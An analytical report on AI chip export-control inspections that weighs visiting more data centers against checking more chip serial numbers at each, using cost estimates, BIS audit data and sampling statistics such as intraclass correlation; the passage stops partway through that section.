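# Splitting inspection effort between more AI data centers and deeper checks at each

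## What are inspectors choosing between?

An AI chip inspection is a visit to a data center to confirm that it holds the AI chips its operator has declared. These chips are specialised processors, such as NVIDIA's H100, that companies use to train and run large AI models. Governments have two reasons to keep track of them. The United States restricts their export and needs to know whether exported chips stay with the buyers it approved. If countries one day agree to limit AI development, they would also have to locate one another's chips before they could check how they were being used.

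Checking every chip would cost too much, so inspectors visit a sample of data centers and check a sample of the chips at each. With a fixed budget, they can either visit more data centers or check more chips at each one. The better choice depends on the cost of a visit, the cost of a check, how strongly missing chips cluster at the same data centers, and what the inspectors are trying to learn.

### The declared list

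*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a basic procedure that needs no new technology. Countries report the data centers that house AI chips, count the chips in each and keep a registry up to date. Inspectors then visit the reported sites and confirm that a random sample of the expected chips is present. From here on, "facility" means one site that holds declared AI chips and that inspectors can cover in a single visit.

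The entries on the list are serial numbers. According to NVIDIA's manual for nvidia-smi, the software that reports on its chips, a serial number is globally unique, never changes and matches the number on the board itself. Inspectors can read it from a printed label and bar code on the hardware, with a software command that lists the serial number of every NVIDIA chip in a machine, or, on some servers, through a built-in management controller (NVIDIA, 2023). Several chips on the same board may share a board serial number, so a list for such hardware needs a second identifier. The examples below assume one serial number per chip.

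Chips sit in servers, servers sit in racks, and racks stand in rows inside a data center. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware* guide for the DGX GB200, a large system, a single rack holds 18 trays with four AI chips in each, or 72 chips. At that density, a facility with 1,000 chips would fill about 14 racks (own arithmetic), which is small for a data center. An inspector looking for a particular serial number therefore needs a map of where the chips are as well as a list of them.

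*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes what a visit involves. Before the visit, the company hands over its export license, its inventory with serial numbers, a rack map, its shipping and receiving logs, and the names of the staff who will accompany the inspectors. On site, the inspectors compare the inventory with the numbers on record, physically check the serial numbers of a random sample of chips, photograph the equipment and write a report. Much of this work, such as handling the documents, traveling to the site and presenting credentials, happens once per visit, however many chips the inspectors check. But they have to find each chip in the sample, read its serial number and record the result individually.

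That last task, a serial check, confirms that one chip, chosen by its serial number from the declared list, is present and real. Inspectors need to check that the chip is real because a label is easier to move than a server. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro. The men allegedly helped smuggle chips to China and had non-working replica servers with serial-number stickers put in their place for inspectors to find.

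Inspectors are looking for diversion, meaning declared chips that someone has removed, sold or moved without reporting it. A missing serial number does not prove diversion, because chips also break and get replaced. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 NVIDIA chips at a US supercomputing center in which staff replaced about 0.45 percent a year. At that rate, staff at a facility with 1,000 chips would replace four or five a year (own arithmetic), and each replaced chip would look like a missing one if nobody had updated the list.

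Inspectors who sample from a list also can never draw a chip that is not on it, so more serial number checks will not help them find undeclared chips or data centers. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) considers chips hidden at declared data centers, either in secret rooms or in plain sight in declared server rooms. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, treat the search for hidden data centers as a separate goal.

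### Sampling in two stages

For a random sample, inspectors choose which chips to check purely by chance. The sample resembles the whole list on average, so they can use the share of sampled chips that are missing to estimate the share missing overall. The operator also cannot know beforehand which chips will need to be in place for the inspection.

The plainest way to do this is to draw serial numbers straight from the complete list, as if from a hat, and go wherever they lead. Statisticians call the result a simple random sample. For chips it leads to a great many places, often for the sake of a single chip. Two-stage sampling avoids this. The inspectors first draw facilities at random, and then draw chips at random inside the facilities they have drawn. If all facilities are the same size and the inspectors check the same number of chips at each, every chip on the list still has the same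 chance of selection. (Where sizes differ, inspectors can restore the balance by giving larger facilities a larger chance in the first draw.)

Survey organisations have long sampled in stages. The UN Statistics Division, in guidance on household surveys in developing and transition countries, gives two main reasons for doing so: it helps in building the list of households to draw from, and it saves money by grouping the interviews. Chip inspectors with a good registry already have their list, so their only reason is the saving. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), an early proposal for monitoring AI training through chip inspections, likewise says that sending an inspector may be cost-effective when one facility holds several of the chips in the sample.

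The alternative in that proposal is to take the sampled chips to a neutral site instead of sending inspectors to the data centers. Avellar and Grunewald suggest a similar scheme, in which owners would have perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship a requested chip to a nearby US embassy or consulate. Under such a scheme, there is little reason to take several chips from the same facility, because doing so would not save inspectors a trip. The question of how to split inspection effort arises when inspectors travel to the facilities.

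### The running example

The calculations that follow use round, illustrative numbers that don't describe any actual country or inspectorate. The evidence on real costs comes later. Suppose 1,000 facilities declare 1,000 chips each, for a total of one million chips. The inspectors have $600,000. Reaching and entering a facility costs $3,000, and each serial check inside costs $30. Entering a facility therefore costs as much as 100 checks, a cost ratio of 100.

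At these prices, a simple random sample is poor value. Checking 950 chips drawn from the whole list would take inspectors to about 613 facilities and cost nearly $1.9 million, about three times the $600,000 budget (own arithmetic). That budget would cover a simple random sample of only about 220 chips.

Two-stage sampling opens up a range of plans. Three of them, which all cost about the same, will recur:

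| Plan | Facilities visited | Checks at each | Total checks | Total cost | Share of cost spent on visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep | 100 | 100 | 10,000 | $600,000 | 50% |
| Middle | 166 | 20 | 3,320 | $597,600 | 83% |
| Wide | 190 | 5 | 950 | $598,500 | 95% |

(Own arithmetic.) The cost of any plan is the number of visits times the cost of one visit with all its checks, or n × (c_v + m × c_s) in these symbols:

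| Symbol | Meaning | In the running example |
|---|---|---|
| N | Facilities that exist | 1,000 |
| n | Facilities visited | 100, 166 or 190 |
| m | Serial checks at each visited facility | 100, 20 or 5 |
| c_v | Cost of one visit | $3,000 |
| c_s | Cost of one serial check | $30 |
| d | Diverting share: the fraction of facilities where diversion occurs | Varies |
| f | Missing share: the fraction of chips missing at such a facility | Varies |

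Under the deep plan, inspectors make more than ten times as many checks as under the wide plan for almost the same money, but they make 90 fewer visits. Whether they learn more depends on d and f.

Suppose that 10,000 of the million chips are missing. In one case, ten facilities have sold all their chips, so d is 1 percent and f is 100 percent. Every chip an inspector checks at those ten is missing, and every chip checked at an honest facility is in place. The first check is therefore enough to tell which kind of facility it is, and the deep plan's other 99 checks there add no information. Inspectors on the deep plan make 10,000 checks and learn the condition of 100 facilities, while those on the wide plan learn the condition of 190.

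Inspectors on the deep plan who find one emptied facility will see that 1 percent of their sample is missing and correctly estimate the national loss at 10,000 chips. If they happen to find two, they will estimate 20,000, and if they find none, they will estimate zero. On the wide plan, each emptied facility adds about 5,300 chips to the estimate (own arithmetic), so finding one more or one fewer by chance changes the estimate less.

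If the same 10,000 chips are instead missing evenly, ten from every facility, d is 100 percent and f is 1 percent. All the facilities are then alike, so it doesn't matter which ones the inspectors visit, and each further check is about as informative as the one before. The deep plan yields more than ten times the evidence of the wide plan, whose extra visits are nearly a waste of money.

Real diversion probably falls between these extremes. Statisticians measure where it falls with the intraclass correlation, which describes how much more alike two chips in one facility are than two chips from anywhere. They measure the resulting loss of precision with the design effect.

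### Estimating a loss and catching one

Inspectors may want either of two things from a sample, and the best plan for one need not be the best for the other.

Inspectors may want to estimate how many chips are missing. A government needs an estimate with a known margin of error to decide whether its export controls work, or whether the missing chips would be enough for a large training run. In the symbols above, the number of missing chips is the overall missing share, d × f, multiplied by the million chips on the list. Every check contributes to the estimate, including those that find the chip present, and a good plan usually gives an estimate close to the true number.

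Inspectors may instead want to find out whether any chips have been diverted. One confirmed case is enough for this, and finding a hundred more missing chips at the same facility adds little. A good plan therefore has a high probability of finding at least one case. Most writing on chip inspections focuses on this aim. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* asks how many chips a verifier must inspect to find at least one from each large training run that breaks the rules. Avellar and Grunewald want any reasonable suspicion of a violation to lead to a follow-up investigation, which can establish how many chips were diverted.

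At a facility that has lost 500 of its 1,000 chips, an inspector needs far fewer checks to catch the operator than to measure the loss accurately. There is only about a 3 percent chance that five checks would all fall on chips that are still present. For catching the operator, five checks are therefore nearly as good as a hundred, and the money for the other 95 would be better spent at another facility. But an estimate of the loss from five checks would typically be off by about 220 chips in either direction, while with a hundred checks the typical error falls below 50 (own arithmetic). That extra precision is of some use to an inspector who wants a total for the whole country, though less than it might seem, because the national estimate also depends on how many such facilities happened to be in the sample.

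The two aims also require different assumptions in advance. Inspectors who want to estimate losses need a rough idea of how unevenly those losses are spread across facilities, while inspectors who want to catch diversion must decide how small a diversion they still want to find. Five checks at a facility will nearly always reveal that it has lost half its chips, but they will miss a loss of ten chips in a thousand about 95% of the time (own arithmetic).

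## What have proposals for AI chip inspections assumed?

Researchers who have estimated how much inspection AI chips need have counted either chips or site visits, and have rarely weighed one against the other. Two calculations from 2023 give a number of chips to check but don't account for the buildings that house them. A 2026 estimate gives a number of site visits but doesn't specify how many chips to check on each. All three are for inspections meant to catch a violation.

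### Drawing chips from the whole stock

Yonadav Shavit of Harvard University wrote *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* to work out how governments could enforce limits on the training of large AI models. In his scheme, every AI chip saves a record, at random moments, of the model it is working on. A single chip with an incriminating record is enough to prove that its owner broke the rules, so the inspectors need only one such chip in their sample. The smallest sample that will probably include one is

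s = (T_m / T) × ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q), where q = H / (a × T × C) × (1 − e^(−r × T_m))

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in Shavit's worldwide example |
|---|---|---|
| s | Chips to check in each monitoring period | About 19,000 (own arithmetic) |
| p | Desired probability of catching the run | 90% |
| C | Chips in the stock | 10 million |
| H | Size of the training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes | About 10^25 |
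| a | FLOP that one chip can perform in a day | 2.6 × 10^20 |
| T | Length of the run | 30 days |
| T_m | Length of the monitoring period | 30 days |
| r | Records that a chip saves per day, on average | 0.1 |

(Shavit writes f for the last of these, but here f already stands for the missing share.)

H / (a × T) is the smallest number of chips that could finish the run in time, and dividing it by C gives their share of the stock. The second part of q is the chance that a chip in the run has saved at least one record during the monitoring period. The product of the two parts is the chance that a chip drawn at random carries evidence. A sample of s chips contains no evidence with probability (1 − q)^s, and the formula sets s so that this probability is 1 − p. When a run lasts for several monitoring periods, the factor T_m / T reduces the sample because inspectors have several chances to catch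 the run.

In the worldwide example, the run occupies about 1,270 chips for a month, or one in every 7,900 (own arithmetic). Shavit calculates that inspectors would need to check about 232,000 chips a year to catch it. He expects each inspector to check at least 1,000 chips a year, so the work would take about 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, had 280 in 2021.

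Larger runs are much easier to catch. With ten million chips as fast as an H100, 58 checks a year would be enough to catch a run of 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP. The number of checks needed grows in proportion to the total stock of chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a count by the research organisation Epoch AI of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. With twice as many chips as Shavit assumed, catching the smaller run above would take around 470,000 checks a year (own arithmetic).

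The formula doesn't account for how chips are distributed across facilities. If the ten million chips were in 10,000 facilities of 1,000 chips each, a monthly sample of 19,000 would send inspectors to about 8,500 facilities to check two or three chips at each, and each of the 232 inspectors would make about 37 visits a month. If the same chips were in 100 facilities of 100,000 each, inspectors would check about 190 chips at every one (own arithmetic). The sample size is the same in both cases, but the first requires far more travel. Shavit's remark that sending an inspector may be worthwhile when a facility holds several of the sampled chips fits the second case, but he doesn't say how many chips it would take. He considers his figure of 1,000 chips per inspector most realistic if owners bring the chips to a central location instead.

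Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald made a simpler calculation the same year in *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. They propose that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces export controls, keep a registry of exported AI chips. Owners would report whenever they resell, lose or destroy one. Every two weeks, BIS would draw serial numbers at random from the registry and ask to inspect those chips.

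The aim is to detect smuggling on a large scale, which they set at 10,000 chips out of an exported stock of one million. The number of checks needed is

ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − N/S)

where S is the stock, N is the number of smuggled chips (not, as elsewhere here, the number of facilities) and p is again the desired probability. With these figures, one chip in a hundred is missing, so a single random check has a 99 percent chance of landing on a chip that is still in place. The chance that two checks both do so is 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98 percent, and for k checks it is 0.99^k. That falls to 10 percent when k equals ln(0.1) / ln(0.99), or about 229. In other words, 229 checks give BIS a 90 percent chance of finding at least one missing chip in a stock of a million. To have the same assurance for every six-month period, BIS would need about 460 checks a year, which CNAS rounds up to one chip in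 2,000.

Neither calculation needs an assumption about clustering. A random draw from the whole registry is equally likely to pick a missing chip whether the 10,000 came from ten facilities or from a thousand. But this holds only if inspectors check every chip drawn, wherever it is. In the running example, the 229 chips would be at about 205 different facilities, and checking them on site would cost about $621,000, slightly more than the whole budget. Inspectors could save on travel by making ten checks at each of 23 facilities instead. But if the missing chips had all come from ten emptied facilities, the chance of detecting one would drop from 90 percent to about 21 percent (own arithmetic).

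The CNAS formula also treats all chips as equally likely to go missing. In practice, though, Fist and Grunewald would have risky buyers inspected more, trusted cloud companies less, and buyers of eight chips or fewer perhaps not at all.

### Sending chips to the inspectors

CNAS calls on-site inspection the "gold standard", but its cost estimate is for a cheaper method in which owners mail chips to inspectors. An owner would have to send the requested chip at short notice to one of 30 US Commercial Service offices. The deadline would be too tight for a chip to arrive from China or Russia unnoticed. Staff would match the serial number, look for signs of tampering, check the package's origin on the shipping receipt, and send the chip back within a day or two. If the chip did not arrive, BIS could investigate the owner or visit the facility.

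Most of the cost is fixed:

| Item | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| 33 staff at $300,000 each | $9.9 million |
| Cameras and scanners | $0.12 million |
| Reserve of 100 replacement chips | $0.8 million |
| 500 checks at $200 each | $0.1 million |
| **Total for 500 checks** | **$10.92 million** |
| **Total for 5,000 checks** | **$11.82 million** |

For each check, CNAS lists $50 to ship the chip, $50 to ship a replacement and $50 of staff time. Return postage may explain the remaining $50 of the $200 total. Ten times as many checks would raise the overall cost by only about 8 percent (own arithmetic), because the staff and offices are paid for anyway.

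Because BIS staff do not travel to the chips, BIS has no reason to cluster its sample and can keep the full statistical strength of a simple random one. But the staff never see the facility, so they learn that a particular chip was close enough to arrive on time and nothing about the chips that were near it.

Avellar and Grunewald revived the idea in 2026 and point to costs that the earlier figures may understate. Embassies and trade offices would need secure storage and staff who can recognise a replica or a serial number moved from another chip. They suggest starting in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia. The burden on owners looks small, because at the replacement rate Avellar and Grunewald cite, random requests at the CNAS rate would add about one swap for every nine that data center staff already make because of faults (own arithmetic).

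CNAS also outlines a pilot costing less than $1 million, in which BIS would use part of its existing capacity for end-use checks to look for randomly chosen chips. BIS made about 1,000 such checks in 2021, on all kinds of exported goods. If BIS officers traveled to the chips, inspections would again include the cost of visits. In the running example, checking 460 random chips a year would require about 410 visits (own arithmetic).

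### Counting visits

In *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* (2026), written for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Onni Aarne and Grunewald propose requiring importers of AI chips to hire a private auditor accredited by BIS. The auditor would visit data centers unannounced, check that the number of servers was as expected, and inspect a few of them, chosen at random, more closely.

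Aarne and Grunewald estimate that about 70 inspections a month for every million chips would give a 95 percent probability of detecting a random chip's diversion within six months, if larger sites get more inspections. This would cost about $2.5 million a year, or 0.005 percent of the chips' purchase price, which is roughly $3,000 per inspection (own arithmetic). They regard the cost as an upper bound, since competing auditors would look for cheaper methods.

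An "inspection" is a site visit in this estimate and a check of a single chip in the CNAS program, so their yearly totals for a million chips, about 840 and 460, are not directly comparable. The targets also differ, since CNAS wants to detect the loss of 10,000 chips, while Aarne and Grunewald want to detect the loss of any one chip picked at random. An inspector who drew chips from the whole list would have to check 950,000 of the million to have a 95 percent chance of including one particular chip (own arithmetic). A few hundred site visits can give the same chance of detecting its loss only if each visit covers a great many chips and reliably reveals a diversion among them.

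Seventy inspections a month, or 420 in six months, can cover enough chips only if the sites are large. If auditors choose each site at random, in proportion to its size, a facility with 1,000 of the million chips has a one in 1,000 chance of each visit and about a 34 percent chance of at least one in six months. Only a facility with about 7,100 chips would have a 95 percent chance. If auditors avoided needless repeat visits, the chance for a facility with 1,000 chips would still be only 42 percent (own arithmetic). The estimate is therefore plausible if most of the chips are in large data centers. To give each of the 1,000 small facilities in the running example a 95 percent chance of a visit, auditors would need at least 950 visits every six months, more than twice as many.

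Auditors must also be able to detect missing chips during a visit, which depends on how the operator removed them. An auditor who counts servers will notice a row of empty racks, but counting will not reveal replicas like those in the Super Micro case, or a chip missing from a server that is still in place. If the operator has replaced only a few servers out of hundreds, auditors who closely inspect a small number will probably miss the replacements too. The 95 percent figure therefore applies to operators who divert a large share of a site's chips and leave a visible gap. If every operator had sold 1 percent of its chips, auditors could visit every site on schedule and still find little.

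### Proposals that leave the numbers open

Other authors describe inspections without saying how many sites an inspectorate should visit or how thoroughly it should check each one. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that seven included on-site inspectors and seven included a registry of chip locations. They recorded which policies each proposal includes and asked how small a facility could become before those policies stopped working.

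*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that random audits of a chip registry would probably be enough to catch diversion, because a data center for frontier training needs so many chips. Whether random audits are enough depends on how many chips there are in total. If 10,000 chips are missing, a 90 percent chance of finding at least one of them takes 229 random checks when the total is one million, and about 4,600 when it is 20 million (own arithmetic).

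Scher and Thiergart suggest random samples in their basic procedure, but they also list a fuller inspection in which inspectors count the chips to make sure that all are accounted for. At the prices in the running example, checking all 1,000 serial numbers at a facility would cost $33,000, so the $600,000 budget would cover 18 facilities out of 1,000 (own arithmetic). Counting chips without reading their serial numbers would be cheaper but would not detect replicas.

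Avellar and Grunewald would reserve visits for high-risk exports and for cases where a cheaper method, such as a video inspection or a signal that shows roughly where a chip is, had revealed something unusual. They propose checking a random sample of chips at each site but don't give its size, and they assess costs qualitatively instead of modeling them. This changes the first stage of sampling, because inspectors would no longer choose facilities at random, but they would still have to decide how many chips to check at each one.

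In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Mauricio Baker sketches, without recommending it, a scheme in which inspectors name a random sample of the chips listed at a facility and ask to see them. He notes that a sample is enough when many chips are missing and the remaining chips do not vastly outnumber them. He also roughly compares the burden of such a system with that of the IAEA's nuclear inspections on three measures: the number of inspections, the number of items examined relative to the size of the world economy, and the cost of interrupting facilities. On each measure, he finds that the burden of AI inspections would be smaller or at most about ten times as large. But he treats the number of inspections and the number of items separately and does not estimate the cost of either, so his comparison does not show how many extra checks an inspectorate could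 make by giving up one visit.

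## What does a site visit cost, and what does each further check cost?

The running example assumes that a visit costs $3,000 and a serial check costs $30, a ratio of 100. Budget and staffing figures from US export enforcement give a rough idea of whether $3,000 is realistic, but the $30 is less certain.

### The cost function

Until now, the cost of a plan has been n × (c_v + m × c_s). A fuller version also includes the cost of running the program and of opening racks:

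total cost = c_p + n × (c_v + k × c_r + m × c_s)

| Term | What it pays for | In the running example |
|---|---|---|
| c_p, program cost | Managers, the registry, training | Outside the $600,000 |
| c_v, visit cost | Notice, visas, travel, security clearance, confidentiality measures, escorts, the report afterwards | $3,000 |
| k × c_r, racks opened × cost per rack | Reaching and opening a rack, interrupting its work | Left out so far |
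| m × c_s, serials checked × check cost | Finding a chip, reading its serial number, making sure the chip is real, recording the result | $30 per check |

Researchers who plan experiments in schools and clinics use similar formulas. *Optimal Sample Allocation Under Unequal Costs in Cluster-Randomized Trials* gives versions for two levels, such as students in classrooms, and for three levels, which would suit chips in racks in facilities. In both, each cost is what one more unit would add to the total. Recruiting another classroom, for instance, costs far more than adding a student from a classroom that has already joined. By the same rule, c_v covers only what an inspectorate would save by canceling a visit, which includes travel but not the program director's salary.

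The program cost can be large. For their private auditing scheme, Aarne and Grunewald estimate, with high uncertainty, that BIS would need three full-time staff for two to five months to set it up and 6 to 14 full-time staff to run it. At the $300,000 per person that CNAS assumed for its mail-in program, running the scheme would cost BIS $1.8 million to $4.2 million a year (own arithmetic), in addition to the $2.5 million for inspecting each million chips. The program cost limits how much inspection a government can afford, but it doesn't affect the split because it is the same whether inspectors visit more data centers or check each one more deeply.

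### The work behind one visit

Each BIS end-use check concerns a particular export and normally involves visiting the buyer, so it is more like a site visit than a serial check.

*Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement of Russia and Belarus Export Controls* (Commerce Department Office of Inspector General, 2026) divides the work of a site visit into five steps. An analyst searches shipping and license records for a risky shipment. An officer arranges the visit with the US embassy and the foreign government. The officer then inspects the goods and collects evidence. The analyst writes up the result and proposes a rating for a supervisor to approve. If the rating is bad, the analyst adds the company to a watch list and may open an investigation. At a data center, checking a hundred serial numbers instead of five would make only the inspection step much longer.

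A visit is of little use without the desk work, which is easy to leave out of a budget. In a second audit, *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026), the Inspector General's staff looked at 642 checks that BIS had planned in China and Hong Kong over five years and found 99 still open. Officers had never carried out 23 of them, and most of the other 76 were waiting for an analyst to rate the result and send it to a supervisor. Half of those 76 had been open for more than a year. In 13 cases, BIS had failed to put companies with unsatisfactory results on its watch list.

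Failed visits also add to the cost. Of 676 end-use checks related to Russia or Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, BIS rated 94 as "unverified", meaning that the officer could not complete them. In one case, the company never replied to BIS and had no premises in Hong Kong, where it was supposed to be. If the same share of $3,000 visits to data centers failed, each successful one would cost about $3,480 (own arithmetic). The real figure would be a little lower, because inspectors would discover some of the problems before they traveled.

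BIS and the Inspector General also disagree about whether to set a number of checks in advance. The Inspector General wanted BIS to work out how many high-risk shipments it should check. BIS refused, arguing that officers would rush their checks to meet a fixed number instead of examining the goods thoroughly. The Inspector General replied that BIS already sets itself yearly targets for end-use checks. BIS's concern would apply to chip inspections too, since an inspectorate that reports only its number of visits has a reason to keep each one short.

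### Estimates of the visit cost

The auditing scheme implies a cost of about $3,000 per inspection, including whatever the auditor does on site. If an inspection included 20 serial checks at $30 each, $2,400 would remain for the visit itself (own arithmetic).

BIS's staffing offers another estimate. The number of end-use checks has risen from about 1,500 a year, and so has the number of people abroad:

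| Fiscal year | End-use checks | Enforcement staff abroad |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 and 2023 | 2,988 over two years | 11 officers |
| 2024 | More than 1,440 | |
| 2025 | 1,840 | 12 officers |
| 2026 | | 25 officials |
| 2027, if Congress approves the request | | 65 officials |

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* gives the 2025 total and reports that officers at embassies and consulates made about 88 percent of the checks. The bureau's *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request* (2025) lists 12 such officers. That is about 135 checks per officer a year, or roughly one every two working days. If an officer costs $300,000 a year, the officer's time would cost about $2,200 per check (own arithmetic).

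Keeping an officer abroad probably costs more than that. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Fiscal Year 2025 President's Budget Request* (2024) asked for $8 million and six positions to keep officers in Finland and Taiwan and add some in Central and South America, or about $1.3 million per position. A year later, the bureau asked for $19.5 million for overseas enforcement and wanted 30 officers abroad, or about $650,000 each. At 135 checks per officer, each check would cost between $4,800 and $9,900 (own arithmetic). These figures are budget requests, not records of spending. They also cover officers' other duties, such as working with foreign governments, and may leave out the analysts at home.

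The visit cost in the running example is therefore plausible but could be several times too low. If a serial check does cost $30, a visit at $2,200 to $9,900 would cost about 70 to 330 times as much (own arithmetic). An inspectorate may not need the exact ratio. According to *Optimal Sample Allocation*, the efficiency gained by optimizing a plan is fairly robust to errors in the assumed costs, at least for the experiments it covers.

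All these estimates are averages, and the cost of one more visit depends heavily on the facility's location. An officer who lives in the same city as a data center may need only a taxi. BIS has relied on two special agents who travel from the United States to cover countries outside its officers' areas. An inspectorate with the same arrangement should make short visits to many facilities near its offices and check more chips at each facility that requires a long flight.

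The places with the most chips to check may also have few inspectors. Aarne and Grunewald say that BIS had a single officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. At 135 checks a year, that officer could not complete the 190 visits in the wide plan, even if they inspected no other goods. Staffing may be improving. Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026) that the bureau has 25 enforcement officials overseas and would have 65 under the 2027 budget request. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, in *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027* (2026), describes the 40 additional staff as export control officers who would monitor how buyers use exported goods. If all 65 worked at the 2025 rate, they could make almost 8,800 end-use checks a year (own arithmetic), though these would have to cover every kind of controlled export.

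Staff who are already nearby cost less to use but may be less suitable. For some end-use checks, BIS relies on staff from the International Trade Administration, another part of the Commerce Department. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies, warns in a review of firearms exports that BIS cannot be sure these staff are qualified and impartial. Inspectors could also avoid travel by asking the operator for a live video tour. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, this takes fewer resources than a visit but is easier to fake, for example with AI-generated video.

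### Racks and serial numbers

At $300,000 a year and 250 working days, an inspector costs $1,200 a day, so the $30 for a serial check pays for 12 minutes of an inspector's time (own arithmetic). Scanning a label in an open rack might take three minutes, which would cost $7.50 and raise the cost ratio to 400. If the inspector needed a server pulled out to make sure it wasn't a replica, and this took an hour, the check would cost $150 and the ratio would fall to 20. These times are guesses, and an inspectorate would have to measure them in a real data center before relying on any ratio.

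A flat price per check also leaves out the cost of opening racks. Suppose that opening a rack costs $100 and that a facility's 1,000 chips fill 14 racks. Five chips drawn at random will be in about 4.3 different racks on average, so opening those racks adds roughly $87 per check. Twenty chips will be in about 11 racks, which adds $54 per check. With a hundred chips, inspectors will almost certainly open all 14 racks, which adds $14 per check (own arithmetic). Later checks at a facility therefore cost less on average than the first few, because more of the chips are in racks that are already open.

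Inspectors can reduce this cost by sampling racks first and then chips inside them. For 20 checks in two racks, opening the racks would cost $200 instead of about $1,090. Inspectors can save more by using the software command that lists every serial number in a machine, because reading a second chip in the same machine takes almost no extra time. But if an operator had emptied only one rack, 20 checks in two racks would be less likely to reveal it than 20 checks spread over 11.

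### The operator's costs

The operator bears some of the cost of an inspection. Its staff prepare the inventory, accompany the inspectors and keep them away from confidential material, and it may lose computing time during the visit. A government that counts only its own spending will tend to choose checks that are cheap for its inspectors, even if they are expensive for the data center. Under Aarne and Grunewald's scheme, importers would pay the auditors as well as their own costs, so they would have good reason to consider both.

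The value of lost computing time can be estimated from the price of a chip. Aarne and Grunewald's figures imply about $50,000 per chip. Spread over five years of constant use, that is about $1.14 an hour, not counting electricity or the building (own arithmetic). The effect on the cost ratio depends on how many chips stop working, and whether they stop once per visit or once per check:

| Operator's cost included | Visit cost | Check cost | Cost ratio |
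|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3,000 | $30 | 100 |
| $3,000 per visit for escorts and paperwork | $6,000 | $30 | 200 |
| All 1,000 chips stop for an hour per visit | $4,140 | $30 | 138 |
| A tray of four chips stops for an hour per check | $3,000 | $35 | 86 |
| A rack of 72 chips stops for an hour per check | $3,000 | $112 | 27 |

Escorts and paperwork make each visit more expensive, which favors deeper inspections, while interruptions for individual checks favor inspecting more sites. Inspectors can influence this balance through how often they pause the work. If all 1,000 chips are working on a single training run, pausing it once for all the checks costs about $1,140 per visit. Pausing it for an hour for every check would bring the ratio of visit cost to check cost below 3. These figures are this report's own arithmetic.

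### Whole days and shared trips

The cost function counts an inspector's time in 12-minute units, but an inspector who has flown to a data center will usually be paid for the whole day. Suppose the $3,000 covers preparation, travel and entry, and each day of checking costs another $1,200 and allows time for 40 checks. A full day still averages $30 per check, but the first check costs $1,200 and the next 39 are free. The 41st check requires a second day and costs another $1,200.

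| Checks per visit | Cost per visit, straight line | Cost per visit, whole days | Visits for $600,000, straight line | Visits for $600,000, whole days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $3,150 | $4,200 | 190 | 142 |
| 20 | $3,600 | $4,200 | 166 | 142 |
| 40 | $4,200 | $4,200 | 142 | 142 |
| 100 | $6,000 | $6,600 | 100 | 90 |
| 120 | $6,600 | $6,600 | 90 | 90 |

If inspection time is paid for in whole days, the sensible choices are 40, 80 or 120 checks (own arithmetic). Inspectors save nothing by stopping after five or 20 checks, since they could make 40 for the same price, or by stopping at 100 once they have paid for a third day and could make 120. They then have to decide whether another day at the same facility is worth more than putting the same money toward a trip to a new one.

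An inspector can still use the time saved by a short visit if another facility is nearby. Five checks take an hour, which could leave the afternoon for a second data center in the same city. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which inspects chemical plants, combines two sites in one trip, a practice it calls sequential inspections.

Shared trips favor the wide plan. Suppose $2,000 of the visit cost is for travel and $1,000 is for preparing for and entering each facility. Visiting two facilities on one trip then costs $4,000, or $2,000 each, instead of $6,000. At the straight-line price of $30 per check, the $600,000 would cover 279 visits with five checks each, up from 190, but only 120 visits with a hundred checks each, up from 100 (own arithmetic). However, inspectors who choose facilities because they are close together no longer have a simple random sample. To keep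 the sample random, they could draw cities or regions first and then facilities within them. Inspectors may also learn less from the second visit if data centers in the same city have the same owner or buy from the same dealers.

Koh's *Optimal Allocations in Two-Stage Cluster Sampling* (1999) replaces the straight-line cost formula with a curve, c₁n^p + c₂n^p m^q. If p and q are both 1, this is the straight-line formula without the program cost. If p is less than 1, costs rise more slowly than the number of visits, as they would if a larger sample contained more facilities close enough to share a trip. With p at 0.9, for example, twice as many visits would cost about 1.87 times as much (own arithmetic). Similarly, a q below 1 makes later checks at a facility cheaper, which roughly fits the cost of opening racks. But a smooth curve can't represent the sudden expense of a second day. An inspectorate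 that pays by the day would do better to price the few plans that fill whole days and compare them directly.

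## How alike are the chips in one facility?

An inspectorate that knows its costs can work out how many checks each plan would allow, but the value of those checks also depends on how alike the chips in a facility are. If one chip is missing, the chip in the next slot may well be missing too, and checking it then adds little information.

### Intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation, written ρ (the Greek letter rho), measures how alike the chips in one facility are. Each missing chip counts as 1 and each chip in place as 0, and ρ is the correlation between the values for two chips picked at random from a randomly chosen facility. It is 0 if finding the first chip missing doesn't change the odds that the second is missing, and 1 if the two chips are always both missing or both in place.

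Even a small ρ can mean strong clustering. Let p be the share of all declared chips that are missing. Once an inspector has found one chip missing, the chance that another chip at the same facility is missing as well is

p + ρ × (1 − p)

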